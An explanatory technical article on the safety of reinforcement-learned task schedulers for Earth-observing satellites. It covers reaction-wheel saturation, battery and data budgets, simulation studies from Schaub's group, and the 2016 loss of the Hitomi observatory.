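# Safety of learned schedulers that manage power, memory and attitude on spacecraft

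## What a learned scheduler decides on a satellite

A learned scheduler is a neural network that chooses whether a spacecraft will next take a picture, turn its solar panels to the Sun, send data to the ground, or slow the flywheels that turn the spacecraft. Engineers train the network in simulation, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and adjusts itself to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Once on board, the network would make these choices many times per orbit without waiting for commands from the ground.

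A series of poor choices by the scheduler can lead to the loss of the whole satellite. If it keeps taking pictures until the battery is empty, the computer and radio shut down along with the camera, and nobody can go up to recharge the battery. Learned scheduling is also still new. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, note that most missions still run on pre-scripted commands with significant human oversight. Much of the research on learned schedulers and their safety comes from Hanspeter Schaub's group at the University of Colorado Boulder, which has tested its networks on variants of one simulated satellite.

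### Ninety-five minutes in low orbit

In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub simulate a 330 kg imaging satellite that circles the Earth about every 95 minutes at an altitude of 500 km. The satellite can tilt forwards and backwards as well as sideways, so it has some freedom in when to photograph a place.

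Suppose a satellite has just come out of the Earth's shadow, and its battery has been running down for half an hour. The power its solar panels deliver depends on the angle of the sunlight. The satellite can turn the panels squarely to the Sun and charge as fast as possible, or it can point its camera at the ground and collect whatever power the panels produce at that angle. In both cases, its essential systems draw 20 watts continuously.

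The satellite soon reaches places that customers want pictures of. In the simulation, it can photograph a target only while it is at least 45 degrees above the horizon as seen from that target, which at this altitude lasts about two minutes at best. Within that time the satellite must turn, settle and take the picture. It turns using reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a motor accelerates a wheel in one direction, the body of the satellite turns in the other. Each picture uses energy for the wheels and the camera, and takes up space in the data buffer, the onboard memory that holds images until the satellite can send them down. Turning towards one target may also make the next one impossible to photograph.

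The satellite can empty its buffer only over a ground station. At 500 km, it stays in view of a station for at most about twelve minutes per pass, and it may pass over several stations in an orbit or none. The transmitter draws extra power during the pass. The simulated satellite does one thing at a time, so it cannot take pictures while it transmits.

Small outside torques continually push on the satellite. Its wheels absorb the push by spinning faster, but a wheel at its maximum speed can absorb no more in that direction. To desaturate the wheels, the satellite fires thrusters that carry away the stored momentum while the wheels slow down. This uses propellant and time but saves some electricity, because fast wheels draw more power than slow ones.

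Then the satellite crosses into shadow again. An eclipse at this altitude can last about 36 minutes, more than a third of the orbit. During that time the panels produce no power, everything on board runs from the battery, and a command to charge has no effect. The battery must hold enough energy for the whole eclipse before it starts, so a scheduler that plans only a few minutes ahead will eventually fail to store enough.

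### Choosing a task and carrying it out

The scheduler has a small, specific role. Whitney and Melville built theirs for a CubeSat, a satellite assembled from standard ten-centimetre cubes, and gave it three actions: drift, charge and desaturate. Their network only picks the action. If it picks "charge", ordinary flight software must then select a rotation rate, work out the satellite's attitude (its orientation in space), find the Sun with a sensor, and turn the panels towards it. "Drift" just cancels any waiting tasks.

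A learned attitude controller works one level below a learned scheduler. It is a neural network that directly commands the torque or speed of the wheels, replacing the conventional control algorithm that a learned scheduler relies on. A bad attitude controller can spoil a single turn, but a bad scheduler can lose the satellite even if every command is carried out perfectly, because it can put the commands in the wrong order, for example by taking three more pictures when the battery needed charging from sunlight.

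In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 application papers and found two demonstrations in orbit, neither of which used a learned network to choose a mission's tasks. In one, the network controlled the attitude of a small satellite, InnoCube, and in the other it moved a free-flying robot at the International Space Station.

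### Observation, action, reward

Reinforcement learning needs the satellite's situation in a form that a program can practise on. The usual form is a loop, which fits on one line:

o = Z(s),  a = π(o),  s′ = G(s, a),  r = R(s, a, s′)

The state s is the complete condition of the satellite and its surroundings at one moment. Z selects the observation o, the part of the state that the network receives. The policy π is the network, which turns the observation into an action a. The simulator G computes the next state s′, R gives the reward r for that step, and the loop repeats from s′. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and training adjusts π to maximize the total reward over an episode.

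Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the policy has to choose an action without access to the full state. In Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's set-up, the hidden part of the state includes the control software's internal variables and every target beyond the next 32.

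What the policy does receive is still a fair amount:

- the satellite's position, velocity, rotation rate and camera direction
- the state of charge (the energy left in the battery as a fraction of its capacity), the level of the data buffer and the speed of the wheels
- the angle between the solar panels and the Sun
- the start and end of the next eclipse and of the next ground-station pass
- the priority of each of the next 32 targets, and its angle from the camera
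- the time since the episode began

All of these values are exact. The simulation adds no sensor noise, a luxury that no real satellite has.

From these numbers the policy picks one of 35 actions, 32 of which are pictures.

| Action | What the flight software does | When the policy chooses again |
|---|---|---|
| Image one of the next 32 targets | Turns the camera to the target and takes the picture once the satellite has settled | On success, when the target is out of reach, or after 300 seconds |
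| Downlink | Switches on the transmitter; data leave only within reach of a ground station | When the data are down, when the pass is over, or after 300 seconds |
| Charge | Turns the solar panels to the Sun; no use in eclipse | After 60 seconds |
| Desaturate | Holds a fixed attitude and fires thrusters to slow the wheels | After 60 seconds |

The policy is rewarded only for taking new pictures, and each reward equals the target's priority, a number between 0 and 1. It gets no reward for charging, desaturation or even delivering its pictures to the ground, so it has to learn by trial and error that these activities make later pictures possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.999. Because this factor is so close to one, keeping the satellite able to take pictures later is still worth a lot.

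A training episode lasts three orbits, a little under five hours. It starts with the battery between 40% and 100%, the buffer at most three-quarters full, and the wheels at up to half their maximum speed of 1,500 revolutions per minute. Between 1,000 and 10,000 targets are scattered over the globe. The episode ends early, as a failure, if the battery reaches zero or a wheel reaches its speed limit. If the buffer fills, the episode continues, but the satellite cannot take more pictures until it has sent some data down.

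*Fault Resilience of Reinforcement-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, by Nagano and Schaub, uses the same basic satellite and describes its wheels in more detail. It has one wheel along each of the three body axes and a spare at an equal angle to the other three. A steady outside torque of 0.1 millinewton-metres, in a random direction, gradually builds up momentum in the wheels. This version leaves out the downlink, which makes 34 actions. One of the two papers gives the battery capacity as 160 watt-seconds and the other as 160 watts, but the intended unit is almost certainly watt-hours, because 160 watt-seconds would power this satellite for only eight seconds.

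### The simulator behind the studies

A policy trained entirely in simulation can only be as good as the simulator. The Colorado group uses Basilisk, an open-source program with separate models for gravity, air drag, wheels, battery, data storage and flight software. *BSK-RL* (Stephenson and Schaub, 2024) describes the package that turns Basilisk into a training environment. The package adds the two commands that standard reinforcement-learning software uses. "Reset" creates a satellite with new random starting values, and "step" carries out one action and returns the next observation and the reward.

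The policy can control the simulated satellite only through its flight-software modes, as on a real spacecraft. When it chooses to take a picture, the simulated wheels must turn the satellite in time. Otherwise, it gets no picture and wastes those minutes. Many earlier studies instead assumed that a satellite turns at a constant rate or that every task takes equally long. Schedules based on these assumptions tend to be either too conservative or impossible to carry out.

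A simulator's speed matters as much as its realism, because learning by trial and error takes a huge number of trials. Basilisk runs about 500 to 1,000 times faster than real time, even for fairly complex spacecraft. In a simple demonstration, Stephenson and Schaub simulated about 165 days per hour on each core of an ordinary Apple processor. Their satellite had four modes (scan the ground below, downlink, desaturate, charge) and had to last five orbits. The penalty for failing was one point, which was also the most the satellite could earn by scanning without a break.

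Early in training, the policy learned to keep the satellite working by charging its battery and desaturating its reaction wheels. It learned to make better use of the ground stations only after about 17 million steps. At the end of training, 94.5% of episodes ran the full five orbits, which is good for a first demonstration but far too low for the policy to fly a satellite on its own. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable, such as when the satellite started in eclipse with a low battery, and the rest came from poor management by the policy.

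### Why plan on board at all

Without a learned scheduler, an optimisation program on the ground usually produces a plan, which operators turn into a sequence of commands and send to the satellite. The satellite executes the sequence without feedback, which engineers call open-loop operation. Nagano and Schaub point out that this works poorly when new requests come in quickly or when the spacecraft behaves differently from the model behind the plan. For example, if a turn takes ten seconds too long, the sequence continues anyway, which can spoil the next picture.

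An onboard policy chooses its next task after each one ends, based on the satellite's actual condition. In *Learning Policies for Autonomous Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling over Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, Stephenson, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub compared this approach with a strong baseline to measure how much schedule quality it gives up. The baseline was a mixed-integer linear program, a standard way to write a planning problem as a large set of yes-or-no choices under linear constraints. They divided each target's window into discrete times, used a separate neural network to predict how long each turn would take, and linked every pair of images that the satellite could take one after the other. A commercial solver then had up to an hour to find the most valuable path through these links. Such a solver returns its best schedule and an upper bound on the total value of any schedule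 in the model.

The learned policies trained for 24 hours on 32 processor cores, which covered 11 to 14 years of simulated flight. "Semi-Markov" in the paper's title refers to steps of unequal length. One picture may take far longer than another, and a training method that counts each as a single step puts too much weight on valuable but slow targets. Stephenson and colleagues got better results when they discounted rewards by elapsed time instead.

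The learned policies and the solver's schedule then ran for ten orbits in the same simulator. When targets were dense and spread evenly over the globe, every learned policy collected more than the solver's one-hour schedule, using about 10 milliseconds of computation per decision. The policies reached about 80% of the upper bound. With fewer targets, the best policy never fell below 90% of the solver's schedule or its bound.

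Real customers do not spread their requests evenly, so Stephenson and colleagues also placed targets at a random selection of the world's 42,000 most populous cities. This test was harder because the targets came in tight clusters that no satellite could photograph completely, and the policy had to decide what to skip. At high density, the best policies collected 77% of the solver's one-hour schedule and 68% of the upper bound. They also missed up to one in ten of the pictures they attempted. The paper's conclusion gives the worst shortfall as 22% below the bound, but 68% of the bound is a 32% shortfall. The 22% appears to be the gap to the solver's schedule.

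Lu and colleagues stress that the upper bound is not a schedule anyone could fly, and that reaching 80% of it does not show that a policy is close to the best possible. The true optimum lies between the solver's schedule and its bound, so a policy at 80% of the bound has collected at least about 80% of the optimum. It has perhaps collected a good deal more, but the study does not establish how much. Beating the one-hour schedule is also a modest result, because the solver had not finished and can take hours on a problem with 10,000 requests over ten orbits. The 10-millisecond figure excludes the day of training and was not measured on a flight computer.

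The contest's biggest limitation for safety is that its satellite, which flew at 800 km with three wheels, had unlimited power and memory. The headline comparison therefore doesn't test whether a policy can keep a satellite alive.

Stephenson and colleagues added a battery in a second set of runs. They left the solver out of these runs because its linear equations can only approximate how a battery charges and drains. The policies ran with a shield, a separate check that replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, in this case charging. With city targets, the best policies charged over oceans and other empty stretches, and often collected nearly as much as a policy that didn't have to manage a battery. With evenly spread targets, there were few empty stretches to charge over. The policies let the battery run lower than the shield's rule allowed, and the shield forced most of the charging.

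## Reaction wheel saturation and loss of attitude control

A satellite whose reaction wheels have reached their top speed can no longer point itself properly. Even if the battery is full and the computer is working, the camera and antenna drift off target, and the solar panels eventually do too. How soon the wheels saturate depends on weak, steady external torque and on the turns that the scheduler commands.

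### Why a wheel fills up

A spinning wheel holds angular momentum h, which is the rotor's moment of inertia J (how strongly it resists a change of spin) multiplied by its speed Ω. The satellite's body, with moment of inertia I, holds momentum too when it turns at a rate ω. Along one axis the total is

H = Iω + JΩ

A motor inside the satellite can move angular momentum between the wheel and the body, but only an external torque can change their total, H. A constant external torque τ adds τt to H over a time t. In low Earth orbit, external torques come from atmospheric drag, the pressure of sunlight, the uneven pull of gravity and the Earth's magnetic field.

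A satellite that holds still has ω = 0, so the wheel has to carry all of the angular momentum H. A steady outside torque keeps adding to H, so the wheel must keep accelerating. The wheel reaches momentum saturation at its maximum speed, after which the torque turns the satellite itself.

Torque saturation is much milder than a wheel reaching its speed limit. It occurs when the controller commands more torque than the motor can give (0.2 N·m for each wheel of the Colorado group's simulated satellite). The motor then delivers its maximum torque, and the turn takes longer than planned. The problem ends as soon as the commanded torque falls within the motor's limit. A wheel at its speed limit cannot supply any torque in the direction that would speed it up further, and waiting does not help.

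### How many orbits the wheels last

The external torque of 0.1 mN·m in Nagano and Schaub's version of the satellite can add 0.57 N·m·s of momentum over one 95-minute orbit (0.0001 N·m × 5,700 s).

To convert this to wheel speed, we need the rotor's inertia. BSK-RL's *Dynamics Base*, part of the training package's documentation, names the Honeywell HR16, a commercial reaction wheel, as the model for the satellite's wheels. Basilisk's *Source code for simIncludeRW* calculates a rotor's inertia by dividing its maximum momentum by its maximum speed. The smallest of the three HR16 sizes holds 50 N·m·s at 6,000 rpm (628 rad/s), so its rotor's inertia is 0.080 kg·m². The figures below assume this size; the largest HR16 holds twice as much momentum at every speed.

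The scheduling studies set the limit at 1,500 rpm (157 rad/s), a quarter of the real wheel's maximum speed. At that speed the rotor holds 12.5 N·m·s. If the whole torque acts along one wheel's axis, the wheel gains about 68 rpm per orbit and goes from rest to the limit in 22 orbits, or about 35 hours. The fastest starting speed in Nagano and Schaub's episodes is 900 rpm. A wheel starting at that speed can store another 5.0 N·m·s and reaches the limit in just under nine orbits.

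This is close to a worst case. BSK-RL fixes the torque's direction relative to the satellite's body. A satellite that always keeps the same side towards the Earth rotates once per orbit relative to the stars, which cancels much of the torque's effect over each orbit. Only the part along the axis perpendicular to the orbital plane keeps adding up.

In the simulation, the episode ends immediately when a wheel passes 1,500 rpm. A real satellite would fail more slowly. With a moment of inertia of 121 kg·m², the largest of the simulated satellite's three, an unopposed torque of 0.1 mN·m would turn it by about 9 degrees in ten minutes and 77 degrees in half an hour. There would be time to rescue the satellite if somebody noticed, but the pictures would be lost almost immediately.

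### What a fast turn needs

Turning the satellite also takes momentum, though only for a while. The wheel speeds up to start the turn and slows down again to stop it. If it accelerates the body for the first half of a turn and brakes for the second half, the peak momentum is

h = 2Iθ / t

where θ is the angle and t the time taken. Halving the time doubles the momentum. At the motor's full torque of 0.2 N·m, a 60-degree turn takes about 50 seconds and briefly needs 5.0 N·m·s, or 604 rpm of wheel speed. That is as much as the outside torque adds in nearly nine orbits. A wheel that starts the turn at 900 rpm would have to reach 1,504 rpm.

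Turns of this size are realistic. If a satellite at an altitude of 500 km is 45 degrees above the horizon as seen from a target, it must point about 41 degrees away from straight down to face that target. Turning from such a target on the far left to one on the far right could require a rotation of up to 82 degrees.

| Wheel speed before the turn | Momentum still available | Orbits to the limit from outside torque alone | Largest full-torque turn that fits |
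|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rpm | 12.5 N·m·s | 22 | Any |
| 450 rpm | 8.8 N·m·s | 15 | Any |
| 900 rpm | 5.0 N·m·s | 9 | 59° |
| 1,200 rpm | 2.5 N·m·s | 4 | 15° |

The last column applies when the turn speeds the wheel up. The same 60-degree turn in the other direction would slow the wheel from 900 rpm to 296 rpm and then return it to 900 rpm, with no danger of saturation. A gentler controller would also need less momentum, but it would delay the picture.

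If a reaction wheel on a real satellite hits its speed limit during the first half of a turn, the body turns more slowly than planned, but it can still stop, because stopping it means slowing the wheel. Momentum stored in the wheels before the turn is harder to handle. It keeps its direction relative to the stars, so when the body turns, the momentum shifts from one wheel to another. Suppose each wheel is limited to 1,500 rpm, and one spins at 1,000 rpm while a second, at right angles to it, spins at 1,200 rpm. A turn of 50 degrees about the third axis can line up all the momentum with the first wheel, which would then need to spin at 1,562 rpm to hold the satellite still. Because the wheel can't exceed 1,500 rpm, the body keeps the rest of the momentum and rotates at about a quarter of a degree per second.

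### What a fourth wheel can do

Nagano and Schaub's satellite has a spare reaction wheel, so its four wheels can produce the same total momentum with infinitely many combinations of speeds. The flight software uses this freedom to slow the wheels without turning the satellite. The speed changes that cancel each other out form what engineers call the null space.

If the three main wheels spin at 900, 300 and 300 rpm and the spare is at rest, the software can slow each main wheel by 250 rpm while spinning the spare up to 433 rpm. The spare's momentum has an equal component along each of the three axes, equivalent to 433/√3 = 250 rpm, so the spacecraft body's rotation does not change. The fastest wheel slows from 900 to 650 rpm.

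Redistribution doesn't remove momentum from the satellite, so it only postpones saturation. If all the momentum lies along one main wheel's axis, this redistribution slows a wheel from 900 rpm to 750, and the satellite can run about a fifth longer before a wheel saturates. Four wheels can also cancel each other's momentum. With the spare at 1,500 rpm and the main wheels each at 866 rpm in the opposite sense, the total momentum is zero, but the spare is at its limit. Firing thrusters would be the wrong response here, because the satellite has no net momentum to remove.

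### Getting rid of momentum

Permanently removing momentum from a reaction wheel requires an external torque, which thrusters can supply. The motor brakes the wheel, which pushes the body in the direction the wheel was spinning. The thrusters push the body the other way at the same time, so it stays still and the exhaust carries the momentum away. BSK-RL's *Actuator Primitives* includes a ready-made set of eight small thrusters for this.

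Desaturating the wheels with thrusters uses little propellant. A small hydrazine thruster gives roughly 2,200 newton-seconds of impulse per kilogram of propellant. If the thrusters sit half a metre from the satellite's centre of mass, cancelling 0.57 N·m·s every orbit uses about half a gram per orbit, or nearly 3 kg per year. A 330 kg satellite can carry enough for several years. However, the simulated scheduler's observation does not include the propellant level and its reward does not account for propellant, so a policy trained this way could desaturate far more often than is desirable on a real mission.

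Desaturation takes time that the policy could use for imaging. Each desaturation lasts 60 seconds, during which the point below the satellite moves about 420 km across the ground. In a region full of targets, the satellite can miss several pictures in that time. One desaturation may not be enough, because a wheel at full torque can shed at most 12 N·m·s in 60 seconds, and the satellite spends part of the minute turning to the fixed attitude in which it fires its thrusters.

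Starting desaturation late is dangerous because the satellite must first turn, using the same wheels that are nearly saturated. If it waits until they reach 1,400 rpm, it could exceed their speed limit during that turn. Turning the panels to the Sun carries the same risk. Interrupting desaturation is safe in itself if the braking and the thrusters stop together, but it leaves the wheels spinning faster than planned if the schedule relied on a complete desaturation. If the thrusters stop first and the wheels keep braking, the satellite's body starts to turn.

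Many satellites in low orbit use magnetic coils instead. A current through a coil makes the satellite a weak magnet, and the Earth's magnetic field exerts a torque on it. The coils use electricity but no propellant, and they can run while the satellite takes pictures. But the torque is small. A coil with a strength of 30 A·m² in a field of 30 microtesla gives at most 0.9 mN·m, so removing 5 N·m·s would take at least an hour and a half. The torque is also perpendicular to the field, so the coils cannot remove momentum along the field's direction until the satellite reaches a part of its orbit where the field points another way.

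Coils can also depend more than thrusters on a correct attitude estimate. To choose the currents, the software has to know the magnetic field's direction relative to the satellite. If it calculates that direction from a wrong attitude, the coils push the wrong way and may even add momentum. Thrusters and wheels are both bolted to the body, so the software can use thrusters to slow a wheel without knowing the satellite's orientation relative to the stars, although it does need correct data about what each thruster does.

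### How a scheduler can fill the wheels

A learned scheduler can saturate the reaction wheels through the tasks it chooses, most simply by repeatedly postponing desaturation, which earns no reward of its own.

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained one policy on a satellite with an oversized battery and a wheel-speed limit too high to matter. It learned only to take pictures and send them down. On the ordinary satellite, without a shield, it survived for 2.38 orbits on average. The published figure doesn't separate empty batteries from overspeeding wheels. By the calculation above, an outside torque of 0.1 mN·m could have added only about 160 rpm in that time, and the wheels started at 750 rpm or less. If some of these failures came from overspeeding wheels, the satellite's own turning must have added much of the speed.

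In a three-orbit training episode, external torque adds at most 205 rpm, so even a wheel that starts at 900 rpm won't reach the limit unless fast turns add more speed. A policy can therefore finish many episodes without desaturating the wheels. Random starting speeds help by exposing the network to wheels already at half their speed limit, but they don't expose it to the effects of going many orbits without desaturation.

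Training under a steady torque seems to help. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained another policy with a constant torque of 0.1 mN·m, then tested it without a shield in runs of 90 orbits. It survived 77% of the runs, compared with 50% for a policy trained in the standard environment. Better care of the wheels can't explain the whole improvement, because the torque also raises power consumption, so the policy learns to be careful with the battery too.

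A scheduler can also choose a series of turns that leaves the wheels no margin. If it picks targets on the left, then the right, then the left again, each turn may be possible from a wheel at rest but not from one at 900 rpm. The policy receives the wheel speeds, so with the right training it could learn to choose turns that slow a fast wheel, or to desaturate over the ocean before it reaches a coast with many targets. Basilisk's *reactionWheelStateEffector* (2017) describes how a slightly unbalanced rotor shakes the satellite when the wheel spins fast. The scheduling package's standard wheels are perfectly balanced, so a policy trained with them never loses a picture to vibration during training.

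### The loss of Hitomi

The most instructive real case is Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray observatory that broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. Hitomi ran conventional software, with no learned system on board, and its wheels, attitude estimate and thrusters failed one after another. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japanese space agency JAXA's investigation, reconstructs the sequence in detail.

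Hitomi worked out its attitude using gyroscopes, which measured how fast it was turning, and a star tracker, a camera that recognises stars, which measured where it was pointing. Gyroscopes have a small constant error, or bias, whose effect would add up over time. The software estimated this bias by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, and subtracted it.

Early that morning, Japanese time, Hitomi turned towards a new target, a galaxy. Contact with the ground ended at 03:13, about nine minutes before the turn was due to finish. After each such turn, the software restarted its estimate with settings that made it settle quickly, because astronomers wanted as much observing time as possible. These settings also made the bias estimate jump briefly to a large value, until star-tracker data brought it down. Earlier jumps had caused no harm, but this time, at about 04:10, the tracker apparently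 lost its stars just after the restart, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour.

The tracker was working again about four minutes later. By then its reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree, since an error of that size builds up in less than three minutes at 21.7 degrees per hour. The designers had set the software to keep its own estimate in such cases, so it rejected every correct measurement from then on. Hitomi was not rotating, but the software calculated that it was and used the wheels to counter the supposed rotation, which set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour.

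Hitomi normally desaturated its wheels with magnetic coils, but these were now working from a wrong attitude and failed to remove the momentum as it built up. At the last contact, shortly before 10:04, the wheels held 112 N·m·s of the permitted 120. Even if they were empty when the trouble began, the average torque over nearly six hours was only about 5 mN·m. This is still about fifty times the torque in the simulated satellite, and it shows how quickly a large spacecraft can use up its margin.

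Hitomi's Sun sensor could have revealed the error earlier by showing that the panels were turning away from the Sun. However, the sensor was accurate only within 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off. To avoid needless interruptions, the designers had the fault check use the calculated attitude instead, which was wrong. Data from three ground contacts that morning also showed signs of trouble, including low power and odd temperatures, but operators had planned only distance measurements at these overseas stations and did not intervene.

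Soon after the last contact, the wheels probably passed 120 N·m·s. The software then switched, as designed, to a safe mode that used thrusters to stop the rotation and find the Sun, but the thruster settings were wrong. Operators had sent them up four weeks earlier, when Hitomi extended a long boom with instruments at its end. One software tool produced some of the numbers with a minus sign, and the next tool needed them without it. The person who typed them in was doing this task for the first time, had no manual and did not know to remove the minus sign. Someone verbally asked a colleague to run a simulation, but nobody explained that it was needed to check the new settings, and nobody verified the result.

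Because the signs were wrong, the thrusters sped up the rotation instead of stopping it. JAXA estimates that at 10:37, about half an hour later, Hitomi was spinning so fast that both solar panels and the boom broke off. According to JAXA's structural analysis, the panels would break at around 150 degrees per second. JAXA gave up recovery efforts on 28 April.

Saturated reaction wheels and incorrect thruster settings together destroyed Hitomi. The spacecraft correctly switched to thruster control when the wheels saturated, but the thrusters had the wrong settings. JAXA told its other projects not to let a satellite ignore star tracker data for long, and to detect a lost attitude from independent measurements such as the Sun sensor and the power from the panels. It also asked them to test in a simulator any new control settings that engineers had not verified before launch.

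A learned scheduler on Hitomi would probably not have prevented the loss. The Colorado policies receive the exact angle between the panels and the Sun. On Hitomi, an angle calculated from the faulty estimate would have looked normal while the true angle grew to 123 degrees. The measured wheel speeds would have been correct, and a well-trained policy might have responded to them by using the thrusters to desaturate the wheels. But if it had used the same table of thruster settings, it could have started the fatal spin a few hours earlier.

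## Battery depletion, full memory and chains of failure

An empty battery can end a mission within hours, while a full memory usually results only in lost pictures. The scheduler has to manage both within the same limited periods of sunlight and ground contact, and a shortage of one resource often leads to a shortage of another.

### The energy budget

Over a short time Δt, the energy E in the battery changes by

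ΔE = (P_sun − P_load) Δt

P_load is the total power that the satellite's equipment draws. P_sun is the power from the solar panels, which in sunlight is

P_sun = S A η cos θ

S is the strength of sunlight near the Earth (about 1,361 watts per square metre), A is the area of the panels and η is their efficiency. θ is the angle between the Sun and the direction the panels face. P_sun is zero in eclipse or when θ is more than 90 degrees.

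The Colorado studies use the training package's default values for anything they don't list. BSK-RL's introductory tutorial, *Getting Started*, gives these defaults. The panels have an area of one square metre and an efficiency of 20%, so they produce up to 272 W when they face the Sun squarely, 136 W when turned 60 degrees away from it and 47 W at 80 degrees. In the tutorial's run, however, the battery gained only about 110 W while the satellite was charging, and the tutorial doesn't explain the difference.

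The camera and the panels are on opposite sides of the satellite. If the satellite photographs the ground directly below while the Sun is high there, the panels face the Sun and the battery charges. Near sunrise or sunset, the same attitude turns the panels almost edge-on to the Sun, so the scheduler has to choose between taking the picture and charging the battery.

The simulator's documentation confirms that the battery holds 160 watt-hours (Wh). BSK-RL's *Dynamics Sims* specifies that battery capacity is entered in watt-seconds. BSK-RL's *Fault Environment Example*, which models a satellite almost identical to Nagano and Schaub's, sets the capacity to 80 × 3,600 × 2 = 576,000 watt-seconds, or 160 Wh.

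A base load of 20 W uses 11.7 Wh during a 35-minute eclipse, about 7% of a full battery. Turning and taking pictures use additional energy. The simulation does not require daylight at the target, so a policy can keep taking pictures in the dark.

The energy for a turn depends on how fast the wheels are already spinning. According to Basilisk's *Module* page on reaction-wheel power, a motor that applies torque u to a wheel spinning at speed Ω draws Ωu/η plus a constant base power, where η is the motor's efficiency (50% by default). Braking a wheel draws no extra power. With the rotor assumed in the calculations above, a 60-degree turn at full torque uses 0.09 Wh if the wheel starts from rest. If the turn speeds up a wheel already spinning at 800 rpm, it uses 0.32 Wh and briefly draws 59 W.

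| Use during a 35-minute eclipse | Power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential systems | 20 W | 35 min | 11.7 Wh |
| Camera, for ten one-minute imaging tasks | 30 W | 10 min | 5.0 Wh |
| Ten 60-degree turns with fast wheels | Up to 59 W | 8 min | 3.2 Wh |
| Transmitter, for one long ground-station pass | 15 W | 12 min | 3.0 Wh |
| Total | | | 22.9 Wh |

This busy eclipse uses 14% of the battery if the satellite's base load is 20 W, but the load may be higher. Nagano and Schaub list the 20 W as the base load of the whole satellite, while the *Fault Environment Example* enters it as the base power of the reaction wheels. The simulator apparently counts that setting once per wheel, because in the tutorial, which has three wheels, the setting is 0.4 W and the battery loses about 1.2 W in eclipse. Four wheels at 20 W each would draw 80 W, and the same eclipse would use 58 Wh, or 36%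 of the battery. The higher load would help explain why Nagano and Schaub's satellite often failed in eclipse with its battery cut to 40% of capacity, since those 64 Wh would usually be enough for an eclipse that used 23 Wh.

After the eclipse, the satellite has about an hour of sunlight to recover. Replacing 23 Wh takes five or six minutes if the panels deliver their full 272 W, or about 15 minutes at the slower rate in the tutorial. Replacing 58 Wh against a load of 80 W takes at least 18 minutes with the panels squarely facing the Sun. The satellite can do some of this charging while it takes pictures, but pointing at the targets may turn the panels away from the Sun.

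### How far a battery can run down

A battery's depth of discharge is the share of its capacity that the satellite has used. A battery with a state of charge of 64% has a depth of discharge of 36%.

A satellite with a 95-minute orbit can go through about 5,500 eclipses a year, and its battery discharges during each one and recharges afterward. The battery gradually loses capacity, and deep discharges and high temperatures speed up the loss. HOMER Energy's *Modified Kinetic Battery Model*, which describes storage on the ground, calculates wear from the same two causes. Designers of satellites in low orbit often limit the normal depth of discharge to 20–40%, so that the battery lasts for years and has a reserve for emergencies. A policy that regularly drains the battery to 10% charge may complete every training episode without failing but wear out a real battery early.

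Wear also changes how much energy a given state of charge represents, because state of charge is a fraction of the battery's current capacity. At 50%, a new 160 Wh battery holds 80 Wh. Once it has lost 30% of its capacity, it holds only 56 Wh at the same reading, which is less than the spacecraft needs for the more demanding of the two eclipses. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, in *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Using Curriculum Learning*, point out that the batteries and panels of initially identical satellites can age differently, so one policy may have to work for a fleet of slightly different spacecraft.

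A real satellite can lose power well before its battery is empty. The voltage falls as the battery discharges, and it falls further while the battery delivers a large current. If several wheel motors accelerate at once when the charge is low, the voltage can drop below the minimum that the electronics need, a condition called undervoltage. Satellites usually have protective circuits that disconnect less important equipment first. If the voltage keeps falling, the computer resets or shuts down.

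The simulator, however, treats the satellite as healthy at any charge above zero, so a policy can learn that 3% is as safe as 60% as long as sunlight is near. BSK-RL's documentation also notes that a satellite counts as alive if its charge reaches zero during a step but the panels have restored some by the end. Since an imaging step can last five minutes, a simulated satellite could run out of energy just before sunrise and keep operating, when a real satellite's computer would have shut down.

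Whether a satellite recovers when sunlight returns depends on its design and on where its panels are pointing. Some power systems can restart the computer directly from the panels. But a lithium-ion battery that has discharged too far can suffer permanent damage, because copper inside the cells dissolves and may later form short circuits. Without heaters, the battery can become too cold to charge safely, and hydrazine propellant can freeze, since its freezing point is about the same as water's. Operators can't send a rescue command to a radio receiver that has no power. If the wheels stopped controlling the satellite's orientation before it shut down, the panels may get too little sunlight to restart anything.

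### The data budget

Memory follows a similar balance:

ΔD = (pictures taken × size of a picture) − (transmission rate × contact time)

D is the amount of data in the buffer. It can't go below zero or above the buffer's capacity.

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's imaging satellite has a 50-megabyte buffer. If a picture takes up one megabyte and the transmitter sends one megabyte per second, as the package's default settings imply, the buffer holds 50 pictures and takes 50 seconds to empty. At one picture a minute, an empty buffer fills in about half an orbit. An episode can start with the buffer three-quarters full, which leaves room for only 12 pictures. A short pass is long enough to empty the buffer, so the danger is that it fills up during a long wait for the next pass.

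The satellite in one curriculum-learning study scans the ground continuously instead of photographing separate targets. Its 5-gigabyte buffer takes nearly three hours of scanning to fill and only 45 seconds to empty. Real satellites often have slower links, and high-resolution pictures can take up gigabytes each, so a full buffer may need several passes to empty.

It is reasonable not to count a full buffer as a failure if the satellite has separate memory for its pictures, because the computer, radio and wheels keep working and the next downlink frees space. Until then, the satellite misses pictures, and a scheduler that keeps trying to take them wastes energy. With fast wheels, each failed attempt can use about 0.8 Wh for the turn and the camera.

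Full memory is dangerous when the spacecraft stores pictures in the same memory it needs to operate. Flight software may have to write temporary files, store new commands or record its own health data, and some of these functions can fail if pictures have taken up all the space. Even if the software keeps running, operators may lack the health data they need to diagnose another fault.

### When one shortage causes another

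The scheduler's observations list the wheels, battery and memory separately, but a problem with one can spread to the others. For example, suppose a wheel saturates when the battery holds 112 Wh, or 70% of its capacity, and the satellite can no longer keep its panels towards the Sun. If the panels receive no light, the battery lasts 5.6 hours (about three and a half orbits) with a 20 W load, or 84 minutes (less than one orbit) with an 80 W load.

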